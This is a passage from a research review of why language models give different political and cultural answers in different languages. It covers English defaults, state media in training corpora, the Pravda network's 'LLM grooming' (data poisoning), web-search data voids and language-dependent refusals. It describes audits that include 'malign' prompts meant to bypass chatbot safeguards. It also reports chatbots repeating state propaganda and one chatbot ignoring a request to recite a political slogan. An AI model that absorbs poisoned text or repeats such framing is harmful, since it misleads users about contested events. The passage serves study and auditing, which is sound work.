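| German | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Dutch | 0.84 | 0.81 |

In seven of the ten languages, the answers were much closer to American values than to those of the country where people speak the language. Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes had little to do with how people in those countries differ. For example, when people were asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation between countries was 59% of the mean. For the models, the standard deviation across languages was only 10% of the mean, because they gave tolerant answers in almost every language.

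Naming a nationality in the prompt helped more than changing the language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also measures whether the models' answers to a single question vary between countries as people's do. On the World Values Survey, the average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt was in the local language and named the nationality, and 0.44 when it named the nationality in English. The corresponding figures for the Hofstede survey were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. The models evidently have some information about Russian or Iranian values, and their answers reflect it most when the prompt is in English. Some of that information may reflect how outsiders see these countries, since one model, told to answer as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

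It is less clear that English text is the cause. Averaged over all eleven languages, the models' answers correlated slightly better with those of German respondents (0.75) than with those of Americans (0.73), and the correlations with Dutch and Japanese respondents were nearly as high. People in these four countries answer so similarly that the data cannot show which country's values the models have picked up. The high correlation with Japanese respondents is also hard to explain by English text. Post-training could produce the same pattern if developers everywhere reward cautious, tolerant answers. The Chinese models in the study did resemble the American ones, which is consistent with this.

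Other studies also found an American lean but differ on the details. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that English prompts produced values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the default answers of eight models, including GPT-5, were closest to the United States among six countries, but Iran came second and Japan was almost as far away as China. That study measured distances on Hofstede's scales. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté consider these scales unsuitable for comparing absolute scores because the published national figures include unreported constants, so the study's rankings may mean little.

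The problem persists in newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models in 13 pairs of language and country. Mentioning the country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to the answers of people in that country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how people in 90 societies judge everyday behaviour. The predictions varied more between societies when the prompts were in local languages, but every model still predicted less variation than the survey had measured.

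### Political positions in fourteen languages

Values surveys are only partly about politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages. Four of the models were from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. The test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions that scores respondents from −10 to +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

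A model's answer to such a questionnaire can depend on trivial things, like which option comes first. For each model and condition, the team therefore sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. It read the probability of each answer directly from the model and reversed the order of options and labels to cancel out biases such as a preference for the first option. The team could then estimate how much each feature affected the result.

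Changing the language often shifted a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, one of the largest effects after that of the political role assigned in the prompt. The role had a far larger effect. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. The roles usually stayed in the same order across languages, so a model playing a left-wing libertarian remained closer to that corner than to the opposite one. Smaller languages such as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the result by about as much as French or German.

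Debevc and colleagues infer that the models probably apply broadly the same political positions in every language, with translation and word probabilities shifting the result a little. That is consistent with a common source supplying the framing, but it does not show that the source is English. The larger models in both families leaned left and libertarian by default, which might reflect English text, post-training or both. If English supplied the framing wherever local text was scarce, one might expect small languages to shift the result less than large ones, but they did not.

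The test is also a poor measure of framing. A model could repeat Moscow's account of 1940 in Estonian without changing its score on either axis, because the propositions concern general topics such as markets and punishment. In the multilingual part of the study, models chose among fixed answers, but framing appears mostly in the details a model selects when it writes freely. In a smaller test in English, asking the models to write an answer before choosing changed their positions.

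### What this view predicts in Estonian and Kazakh

If English supplies the framing in every language, the question about Estonia in 1940 should get the Hitler-and-Stalin answer in Estonian, Russian and English. On the state-media view, Moscow's account should be more common in Russian. Smirnov found that ChatGPT analysed one document differently in Russian and Ukrainian, which is a small piece of evidence against a strict English default.

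The two views predict different Kazakh answers to questions about Kazakhstan, such as those about the unrest of January 2022. English-language reports mostly described protests over fuel prices and a deadly crackdown, while the Kazakh government blamed terrorists. If English supplies the framing, a Kazakh answer should describe protests and a crackdown. If state media supplies it, the answer should put more of the blame on terrorists. Such an answer would not show that the framing leaked from Russian, however, because officials in Moscow also spoke of terrorists and outside interference, so it could have come from either government.

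The views also disagree about rare languages. Waight and colleagues expect local institutions to have the most influence in these languages, while the English view expects their framing to stay closest to English because they have too little text of their own to change it. The comparison of 37 countries counts against the strict version of the English view, since answers that simply translated English framing would not have grown more favourable to governments with less press freedom. The vaccine answers, however, are evidence for the English view.

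Both could be right about different topics. The values surveys are about religion, sex and work, while the state-media studies are about governments and leaders. A model answering in Russian might give nearly American answers about casual sex and still describe the Russian government more favourably than it does in English. In that case, English would supply the default framing, and local text would displace it on subjects local writers cover heavily.

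A test of this view in Kazakh could build on *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), for which native speakers prepared World Values Survey questions in both Kazakh and Russian. Researchers could check whether a model's Kazakh answers are closest to the values of people in Kazakhstan, Russia or the United States. If Russian framing of disputed events appeared in Estonian or Kazakh answers but not in English ones, an English default would be hard to accept as the explanation.

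## The view that missing sources, weak language skills and safety rules explain the differences

Some researchers think that propaganda in the training data explains little of what users see. They differ from proponents of the state-media view and the English view, who assume that a model learned its framing in training. A chatbot that repeats a Kremlin claim may have found it through a web search on a topic with few other sources. It may also have misread a reliable source, or given an answer that it would not repeat if asked again. A chatbot that will not discuss Vladimir Putin in Russian may be applying a safety rule that works differently in English.

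### How web search gets into an answer

Most chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The software turns the question into search queries, gets a ranked list of pages from a search engine and adds passages from some of them to the model's input. The model then predicts its answer from the question and the passages together, so the probability of a given answer changes from

p(answer | question, θ) to p(answer | question, passages, θ).

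The weights θ are the same in both expressions, so a passage from a propaganda site can change an answer even if the training data contained nothing from that site. The problem is also simpler to fix, because a developer can block the site without retraining the model.

A model with no home-language effect of its own could still give a more pro-Russian answer in Russian, because a Russian query tends to bring up Russian pages. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a test by Latvian investigative journalists, Grok's sources for answers in Russian included two articles from *Izvestia* and one from Baltnews, a subsidiary of the state outlet Sputnik. A chatbot can also cite pages in a different language from the question. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. When asked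 in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT each time cited the same English article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

An answer in Estonian could pick up Russian framing from web search results. This would look like leakage, but the model would not have learned the framing, and the answer could change as soon as the search results did. Researchers can rule this out by switching off web search, as they did for one Estonian benchmark.

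Web search does not reliably improve answers either. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on 18 years of claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that search helped only moderately.

### The Pravda network

The main dispute over training and search concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites separate from the older Russian site Pravda.ru. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, including small ones such as Irish. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone visits the sites. For example, one of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the sites were meant for AI models, and called the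 tactic "LLM grooming".

The best-known evidence that it works is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact, though there had been none.

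Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure from ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used 13 English prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, and five about details that appeared in Pravda articles but were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

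Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing the full set, and for combining claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted refutations separately, though it scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. The malign prompts are a bigger problem. They made up a third of the total, and NewsGuard gave one figure for all three kinds of prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the malign ones raised it. However, the Truth Social question produced errors without any attempt to evade safety filters.

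Timing may also have mattered. Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results. By then a web search could turn up articles refuting some of the same claims, and the companies had had time to fix the failures. Companies do react to such tests. After NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Microsoft's search engine Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company. The two Pravda tests differ much less on citations than on false claims. In NewsGuard's test, 12% of the answers linked to a Pravda article, compared with 8% in the later test.

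Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to data voids, or gaps in online information. All 34 came from the ten narrow prompts. The three prompts on well-known falsehoods produced none, although they accounted for 96 of the 416 answers. The team argues that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest, since *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of NewsGuard's report, also describes how propaganda exploits these gaps.

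Grooming and data voids are also hard to separate. A network that floods the web in dozens of languages will succeed most on topics nobody else has written about, whether or not its owners targeted them. Such gaps are fairly rare in English but may be common in Irish, so a chatbot that searches only in Irish could still encounter a data void on a claim that English-language media have thoroughly debunked.

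Citations come from search, so they are weak evidence of what a model learned in training. Dates are better evidence. One of NewsGuard's prompts was about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. A Pravda site reported on the video on 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. Pretraining ends months before a model's release, so the chatbots almost certainly found this story through search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), supports this. It found only 37 Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000 in English, so the network has a better chance of influencing models trained since then.

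DFRLab also has evidence that models learn from Russian state media. It took a version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B without post-training and gave it the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, though a model can learn from text it cannot reproduce.

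Data voids can exist in training data as well as in search results. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 81% and repeated 3%, while the remaining 16% of answers left it unclear whether the claim was true. If at least one certified organisation had published a fact-check, the models rejected the fabrication 93% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims, which may explain part of this gap. But the models also used the particular vocabulary of corrections published in time for their training, which suggests they had learned from those corrections. Where the training data contains no correction, there is less to counter the false version, and the data-void explanation becomes hard to distinguish from the state-media view.

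### Answers that change between identical runs

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance is involved. If the model gives token i the score s(i), the probability of choosing it is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. With only two candidates that score 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. If the choice is between "yes" and "no" at the start of an answer, it can decide everything that follows.

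The accuracy of early chatbots varied between products and between runs. In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues ran 28 prompts about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine four times each on Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat (*Stochastic lies*, 2024). They compared the answers with a baseline from three experts. Bard's answers fully matched the baseline in 73% of cases, Perplexity's in 64% and Bing Chat's in 56%. In the worst case, two runs of the same prompts on one chatbot differed in accuracy on more than half of the prompts.

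Variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of language. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 30% of runs in both Estonian and English. If a researcher asks once in each language, the two answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though language makes no difference.

By 2025 the problem had shrunk. When Alyukov and colleagues compared runs of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, the answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in only 3–4% of cases, partly because so few supported one. Gemini's runs differed in 17% of cases. Gemini supported false claims 13.5% of the time, so two runs would have differed in about 23% of cases if those errors had fallen on prompts at random. Much of Gemini's apparent support for Kremlin claims was therefore probably chance.

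Models may also make errors by misreading their sources. Makhortykh and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of Perplexity's references were to sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin, yet more than a third of its answers differed from the experts' baseline. They conjecture that a model may pick up a false claim from a Reuters article that mentions it only to refute it. If models misread more often in languages they know less well, propaganda claims could appear in those languages with citations to respectable sources. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which compared models on 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, found that performance varied significantly between languages.

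### Safety rules that depend on the language

Models learn to refuse some questions during post-training, and developers may also add filters that block a question before it reaches the model. Either safeguard can differ by language, on purpose or because developers tested it more in some languages than in others.

Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Putin, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search could find the answer. Its refusals broadly matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to leaked data related to the Russian search company Yandex. A filter meant to keep Bard away from sensitive politics in Russian could have had the same result,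 so the match does not show that Google was following those guidelines. The state-media view explains the refusals poorly, since a model that had absorbed a lot of Kremlin text would have plenty of material for answering questions about Putin.

Urman and Makhortykh also found more false claims in Russian and Ukrainian than in English, including from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes overall. The Ukrainian errors could come from Russian leakage, but they could equally reflect the models' weaker Ukrainian, because false claims can include errors that don't serve the Kremlin, such as the wrong birthplace for a politician. Weak language skills are a less convincing explanation for the Russian errors, because the training data contains so much Russian text.

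A test of six models, described in the Kyiv Independent, provides a clearer case of different rules. The questions covered seven well-documented facts of the war. Yandex's assistant Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the English questions, or six out of seven in both cases if the tester asked each question once. Alice could evidently produce an answer to most of the questions, so ignorance is unlikely to explain its refusals in English.

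Safety rules can also affect what an answer leaves out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 14 models' answers about political figures for both "hard censorship", such as refusals and canned denials, and "soft censorship", in which a model answers but omits or plays down important facts. Soft censorship is a kind of framing. It could explain the gap that remained after Waight and colleagues dropped refused questions, if a rule makes a model leave out criticism more often in Chinese. This possibility weakens one argument for the state-media view.

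### Why recent tests report different rates

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. NPR, which also worked with NewsGuard, tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The table lists these tests alongside the earlier ones.

| Test | Languages | Prompts behind the rate | What the rate counts | Rate |
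| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | English | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeats a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | English | Well-known and obscure claims | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Neutral, biased and malicious | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
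| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | English, Mandarin | Neutral and leading | Repeats a false claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, August 2026 | English | Neutral and leading | Fails to debunk a false claim clearly | About 25% |

The ISD figure measures something different from the others, because an answer can cite RT and still reject what RT reported. It also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to malicious ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. The data-void explanation fits this result well, because most of the questions covered broad topics, such as peace talks and refugees, on which there is plenty of other reporting. Language made little difference, with Russian sources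 in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 each in German and French. But the test covered five languages that all have a lot of text online, and it did not include Russian.

NPR reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard had warned of Chinese misinformation a month earlier, but their results in English were almost the same. The measures differ slightly, since NPR counted muddled answers as failures and NewsGuard usually scores non-answers separately. NPR's result was good news because the chatbots were less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a falsehood entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. Google objected that such queries are rare in normal use. An earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages, which DW reported, also found that chatbots confirmed false claims in a little over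 a quarter of 2,100 answers.

Mandarin is the only language in the table dominated by one state's media, and it has the highest rate for ordinary prompts. The gap with English is nine percentage points, or about 20 of the 220 answers in each language. Each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin is a difference of three answers. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English than in Mandarin. If language made no difference, at least eight of the 11 would still do worse in Mandarin about one time in nine. The overall gap is harder to attribute to chance, although all the answers concern the same ten claims.

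Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. When asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited the state news agency Xinhua. Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik also appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones.

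The topic mattered more than the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of the false claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because local Taiwanese news gets little international coverage. That explanation makes sense for English but is less convincing for Mandarin, because Taiwan has a free press that publishes in Chinese. Reliable reports probably exist, but state media may rank above them in search results.

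### What these explanations leave over

Search and data voids explain the Pravda citations and newly invented stories well. They cannot explain the results for GPT-3.5, which answered Waight and colleagues' questions from its weights alone and was still more favourable to China in Chinese. Chance would not shift several models in the same direction over hundreds of questions, though it can make any single pair of answers differ. Weak language skills also do not explain why the favouritism in the 37-country study was mostly limited to a language's own state.

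Safety rules can explain silence and omissions more easily than slogans. Lin and Blachez found stock phrases of Chinese propaganda in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. Inflection's chatbot refused a request in English to write a post based on a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister. In Mandarin, it ignored the request and declared that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A safety rule might explain why it didn't write the post, but the declaration must have had a source, such as training text, search results or a scripted reply.

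The audits of false claims also use material on which training matters least. NPR's 15 narratives, for example, had all appeared since December 2025, so many were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. The Russian state account of Estonia's annexation, by contrast, has been in print since 1940. It can mislead without any false statements, so a chatbot that gave it in Estonian could pass a test that checks only for false claims.

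## What the web in small languages is made of

Russian framing can reach an Estonian answer by the text route only if Estonian pages already contain it. Whether they do depends on who writes those pages, and this varies widely among small languages. State outlets write a sizeable part of the Belarusian and Uyghur web, while Bemba, a language of Zambia, has almost nothing online except religious text.

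### State outlets

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for pages from state media in two collections drawn from Common Crawl, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb2 (other languages). "State media" means any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so both the BBC and RT count. The ratings came from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. The team reduced the database's seven levels to two, "controlled" and "independent". The table shows some of the languages with the highest shares. The last column is the product of the two before it.

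| Language | Pages from state media | Part of these from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |

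State media account for only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Both languages have many state media pages, but far more pages of other kinds. Estonian is not among the 14 languages with the highest shares, so its share must be below 5.1%, and much of that probably comes from Estonia's own public broadcaster. The study left out languages with fewer than 100,000 pages, which may have excluded Tibetan.

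These figures classify pages by outlet, not by content, so they include a weather report from a state agency but leave out a private site that repeats Moscow's wording. The "controlled" category also includes outlets with opposing politics. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US agency behind Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) and Radio Free Asia into it, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. Some of the controlled Uyghur pages may therefore come from Radio Free Asia, which reported on mass detention in Xinjiang, and others from Chinese outlets that called the camps vocational training centres.

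American-funded sites may supply a substantial share of the text in several of these languages. Burchell and colleagues found that news and media sites supplied 61% of the Crimean Tatar documents in their corpus, 32% of the Turkmen ones and 30% of the Kyrgyz ones. They cite the regional sites of RFE/RL and Voice of America among the news sites that make up a significant part of some datasets. A model could therefore pick up the US government's framing from Turkmen text, as well as the Turkmen or Russian government's. The Uyghur data points more clearly to Chinese government framing, since 36% of the documents came from Chinese .cn addresses, and sites in China have to follow its censorship rules whoever owns them.

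For Belarusian, it matters how much Minsk's framing overlaps with Moscow's. Stakovetsky, in *The Representation of Ukraine in Belarusian State News*, collected more than 5,500 articles about Ukraine that the state agency BelTA published between November 2024 and October 2025. Typical expressions include "the illegitimate Kyiv regime". Belarusian state media routinely invite Russian commentators, but in Stakovetsky's view the outlets' rhetoric has not merged completely with Moscow's. BelTA publishes in both Russian and Belarusian, and a training corpus does not record whether a Belarusian article was translated from Russian or written in Belarusian by a journalist. A model that absorbs the article's framing shows leakage in the first case and something closer to a home-language effect in the second.

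Russia and China also publish directly in their neighbours' and minorities' languages. Sputnik has run editions in languages including Kazakh, Georgian and Latvian, and the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has Tibetan and Uyghur editions online. It is unclear how many of these pages end up in training data.

### Why one news agency can dominate a topic

BelTA's output shows how much the size of a language matters. The corpus from Burchell and colleagues has 2.32 million Belarusian documents and 884.7 million Russian ones. Suppose that 1% of the documents in each language are about Ukraine, and that all 5,500 BelTA articles enter the corpus once in each language. Both assumptions are invented, and the corpus is in fact older than the articles. BelTA's share of the text about Ukraine would then be

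Belarusian: 5,500 / (0.01 × 2,320,000) = 5,500 / 23,200 ≈ 24%

Russian: 5,500 / (0.01 × 884,700,000) = 5,500 / 8,847,000 ≈ 0.06%.

One agency, BelTA, would supply about 24% of the Belarusian text about Ukraine in a single year, and hardly any of the Russian. The 24% depends heavily on how common the topic is assumed to be. If 5% of Belarusian documents were about Ukraine, BelTA's share would fall to about 5%. But its share in Belarusian would still be 381 times its share in Russian, as long as the topic is equally common in both languages.

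State outlets also write about politics more than the average website, so their share of political text is larger than their share of all text. Suppose 60% of the pages from controlled outlets are political, compared with 15% of all Belarusian pages (these numbers are also invented). The 4.7% in the table would then become 4.7% × 0.60 / 0.15, or about 19% of political text. Waight and colleagues found the same kind of concentration in Chinese text about leaders and institutions.

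### Scripture and small Wikipedias

Many of the smallest languages have too little political text for any state to dominate. *FineWeb2* (2025), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports that the data for many of its small languages consists almost or even entirely of text related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In the newer corpus from Oepen and colleagues, biblical sites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages, and nearly all of those in Bemba. A model is unlikely to learn a neighbouring state's account of a war from such text. If it can discuss the war in Bemba, it must have learned most of what it knows from other languages. Transfer therefore matters more for these languages than the text route.

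Where Wikipedia dominates a language's web text, a few volunteers can determine much of what a model reads in that language. In the corpus from Burchell and colleagues, Wikipedia supplied 90% of the documents in Santali, a language of eastern India, and 62% of those in Occitan. Small editions are easier to capture than large ones because fewer people are there to object. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and slanted its articles on the Second World War towards the far right. That framing was local, but a group sympathetic to a neighbouring state could introduce that state's framing in the same way.

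Small Wikipedia editions are probably neglected more often than they are captured. In Nasha Niva's *They restored public order without giving in to demands for new elections*, an article about Elon Musk's online encyclopedia Grokipedia, a Belarusian Wikipedia editor says small editions lack the people to keep their articles up to date. Editors also translate articles from larger editions, which could bring in those editions' framing along with the facts. It is unclear how often they translate from Russian or Chinese, and how much they change.

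### Machine-translated pages

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) reports on 6.38 billion sentences that have a translation somewhere on the web. Of these, 57.1% exist in three or more languages. Few publishers pay people to translate a page into many languages, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated. Translated sentences in the ten largest languages exist in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten smallest. The 57.1% excludes sentences that have no translation, so it does not show that most of the web is machine-translated.

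Much of this text may have little to do with politics. The more languages a sentence appears in, the shorter and more predictable it tends to be. English sentences that appear in eight or more languages average 60 characters, compared with 104 for those that appear in two. This pattern would fit product listings and advice pages better than commentary on a war.

Translation can also damage a text's meaning. In *BelarusianGLUE*, Aparovich, Harytskaya and colleagues (2025) checked 100 Belarusian–English sentence pairs from each of four large collections and found that between 7% and 41% were natural and correctly translated, depending on the collection. A model that learns from bad translations might give a confused answer instead of a slanted one.

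Developers remove only some of this material. Burchell and colleagues delete pages whose HTML shows signs of a translation tool, but their filter misses translated pages without such signs. Human readers also disagree about what to flag. When native or fluent speakers checked the corpus from Oepen and colleagues for unnatural text, including obvious machine translation, one Czech reader flagged 34% of documents and another only 1%.

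*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) describes a machine-generated content farm on free hosting services that supplied 1.4 million of the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. These were 5.3% of the documents but, because they were long, contained 12.3% of the words. The farm hardly existed before 2022, yet it made up 38.7% of one crawl from early 2023. It was the largest defect found by a language model that was given tools to search the corpus for systematic defects. A native speaker then checked samples without knowing why each document had been chosen, and judged 74% of the farm's documents defective, compared with 8% of documents chosen at random.

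Šuppa and colleagues describe the farm as spam and do not examine its politics. But the farm's text passed FineWeb2's filters, and most of it would have passed stricter ones. If spammers can supply an eighth of the words in a language with five million speakers, a propaganda operation such as the Pravda network could presumably do the same.

### Pages filed under the wrong language

Automatic language detectors have trouble telling closely related languages apart. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) audited 205 datasets by hand and found that text in small languages tended to be worse, and that detectors often confused a language with a larger relative. Newer collections do better on average. *GlotCC* (2024) checked 653 languages in its own corpus and found that an average of 93% of the text was in the right language, though it left out languages it could not identify.

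Some languages are much worse than this average. Speakers who checked the Bosnian data from Oepen and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The detector had no category for Serbian in Latin script, so it labelled most such pages Bosnian. Serbian web addresses supplied 34% of the documents, and Bosnian ones 15%. A developer who used this file to teach a model Bosnian would mostly be training it on Serbian. The file probably also includes some Serbian state media, given how much of the Latin-script Serbian text in FineWeb2 comes from controlled outlets. Serbian and Bosnian accounts of the wars of the 1990s differ sharply, so the mislabelling could bring Serbian framing of those wars into a model meant to learn Bosnian.

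Collections of text in other small languages have similar problems. *MC²* reports that a third of the text labelled Uyghur in OSCAR, an older collection, was Kazakh or Arabic. The Latgalian data from Oepen and colleagues has more segments in Latvian (41%) than in Latgalian (36%), a regional language of eastern Latvia. Of their Tajik documents, 15% came from Tajikistan's web addresses and 46% from Uzbekistan's. Some of the documents from Uzbekistan may be by Tajik speakers there, and others may be Uzbek in Cyrillic script.

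The data for the languages most often compared with Russian look cleaner. The detector identified 90% of segments in the Belarusian and Kazakh data as the right language and 92% in the Ukrainian data, close to the 94% for Russian. Slovak, a smaller relative of Czech, also seems to have few such errors. Šuppa and colleagues tested a rule for finding Czech text mislabelled as Slovak, and it matched only 0.12% of documents, though it may have missed some.

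These labels are not part of the text a model trains on, so a misfiled page does not by itself change what the model learns. The label matters when developers repeat small-language text to give it more weight, because they repeat the misfiled pages too. It also matters for research, because a test with an Estonian-only model works only if the "Estonian" file contains no Russian.

### How cleaning changes the share of state text

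Removing duplicates can raise or lower the share of state text. Suppose a crawl contains 100 documents in a small language, of which 20 are state news articles, 50 are Wikipedia pages and 30 are something else. If the 50 Wikipedia documents are ten pages each saved five times, removing the copies leaves 60 documents, and the state's share rises from 20% to 33%. If instead the 20 state articles are reprints of four agency stories and nothing else repeats, the state's share falls to 4 out of 84, or about 5%.

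Both kinds of repetition occur in practice. When Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all their Occitan text, Wikipedia's share of the documents fell from 62% to 25%, though their corpus also started from much more raw text than its predecessor. Removing repeats across the whole dataset from Li and colleagues would cut its state articles from 118 million to 58 million. After removing duplicates, FineWeb2's software partly reverses the effect by copying documents back in according to how often they appeared in the original crawl, unless they appeared more than 1,000 times. A widely reprinted state article can therefore regain some of its weight.

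Quality filters probably favour state news, because they select for long, grammatical and well-edited text. Burchell and colleagues, for example, discard documents of fewer than 500 characters, which should remove more forum posts than news reports. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nvidia's training dataset Nemotron for 306 web domains linked to the Pravda network. These domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. However, the list probably included ordinary newspapers called *Pravda*, and Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching documents in Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda. The result is therefore better evidence that the filter favours news than that it favours propaganda.

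Publishers do some of the filtering themselves by blocking crawlers. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to about 60% in mid-2024 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump to publishers blocking crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. This makes little difference to English as a whole, where state media supply only 0.19% of pages. It could matter much more in Belarusian or Kazakh, but the FineWeb2 data for those languages ends in mid-2024, too early to show whether the same thing happened.

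### How much of it is propaganda

Apparently nobody has measured what share of the Estonian, Belarusian, Kazakh, Uyghur or Tibetan text in a training corpus is propaganda. Vilnius University's *The First in the Baltic Region* (2025) describes the nearest thing, a Lithuanian collection of 1,000 articles. The articles came from six websites that regularly spread hostile narratives, from people known for disinformation and, for comparison, from the public broadcaster. Two people labelled each article without knowing its source and found almost no propaganda in the broadcaster's articles.

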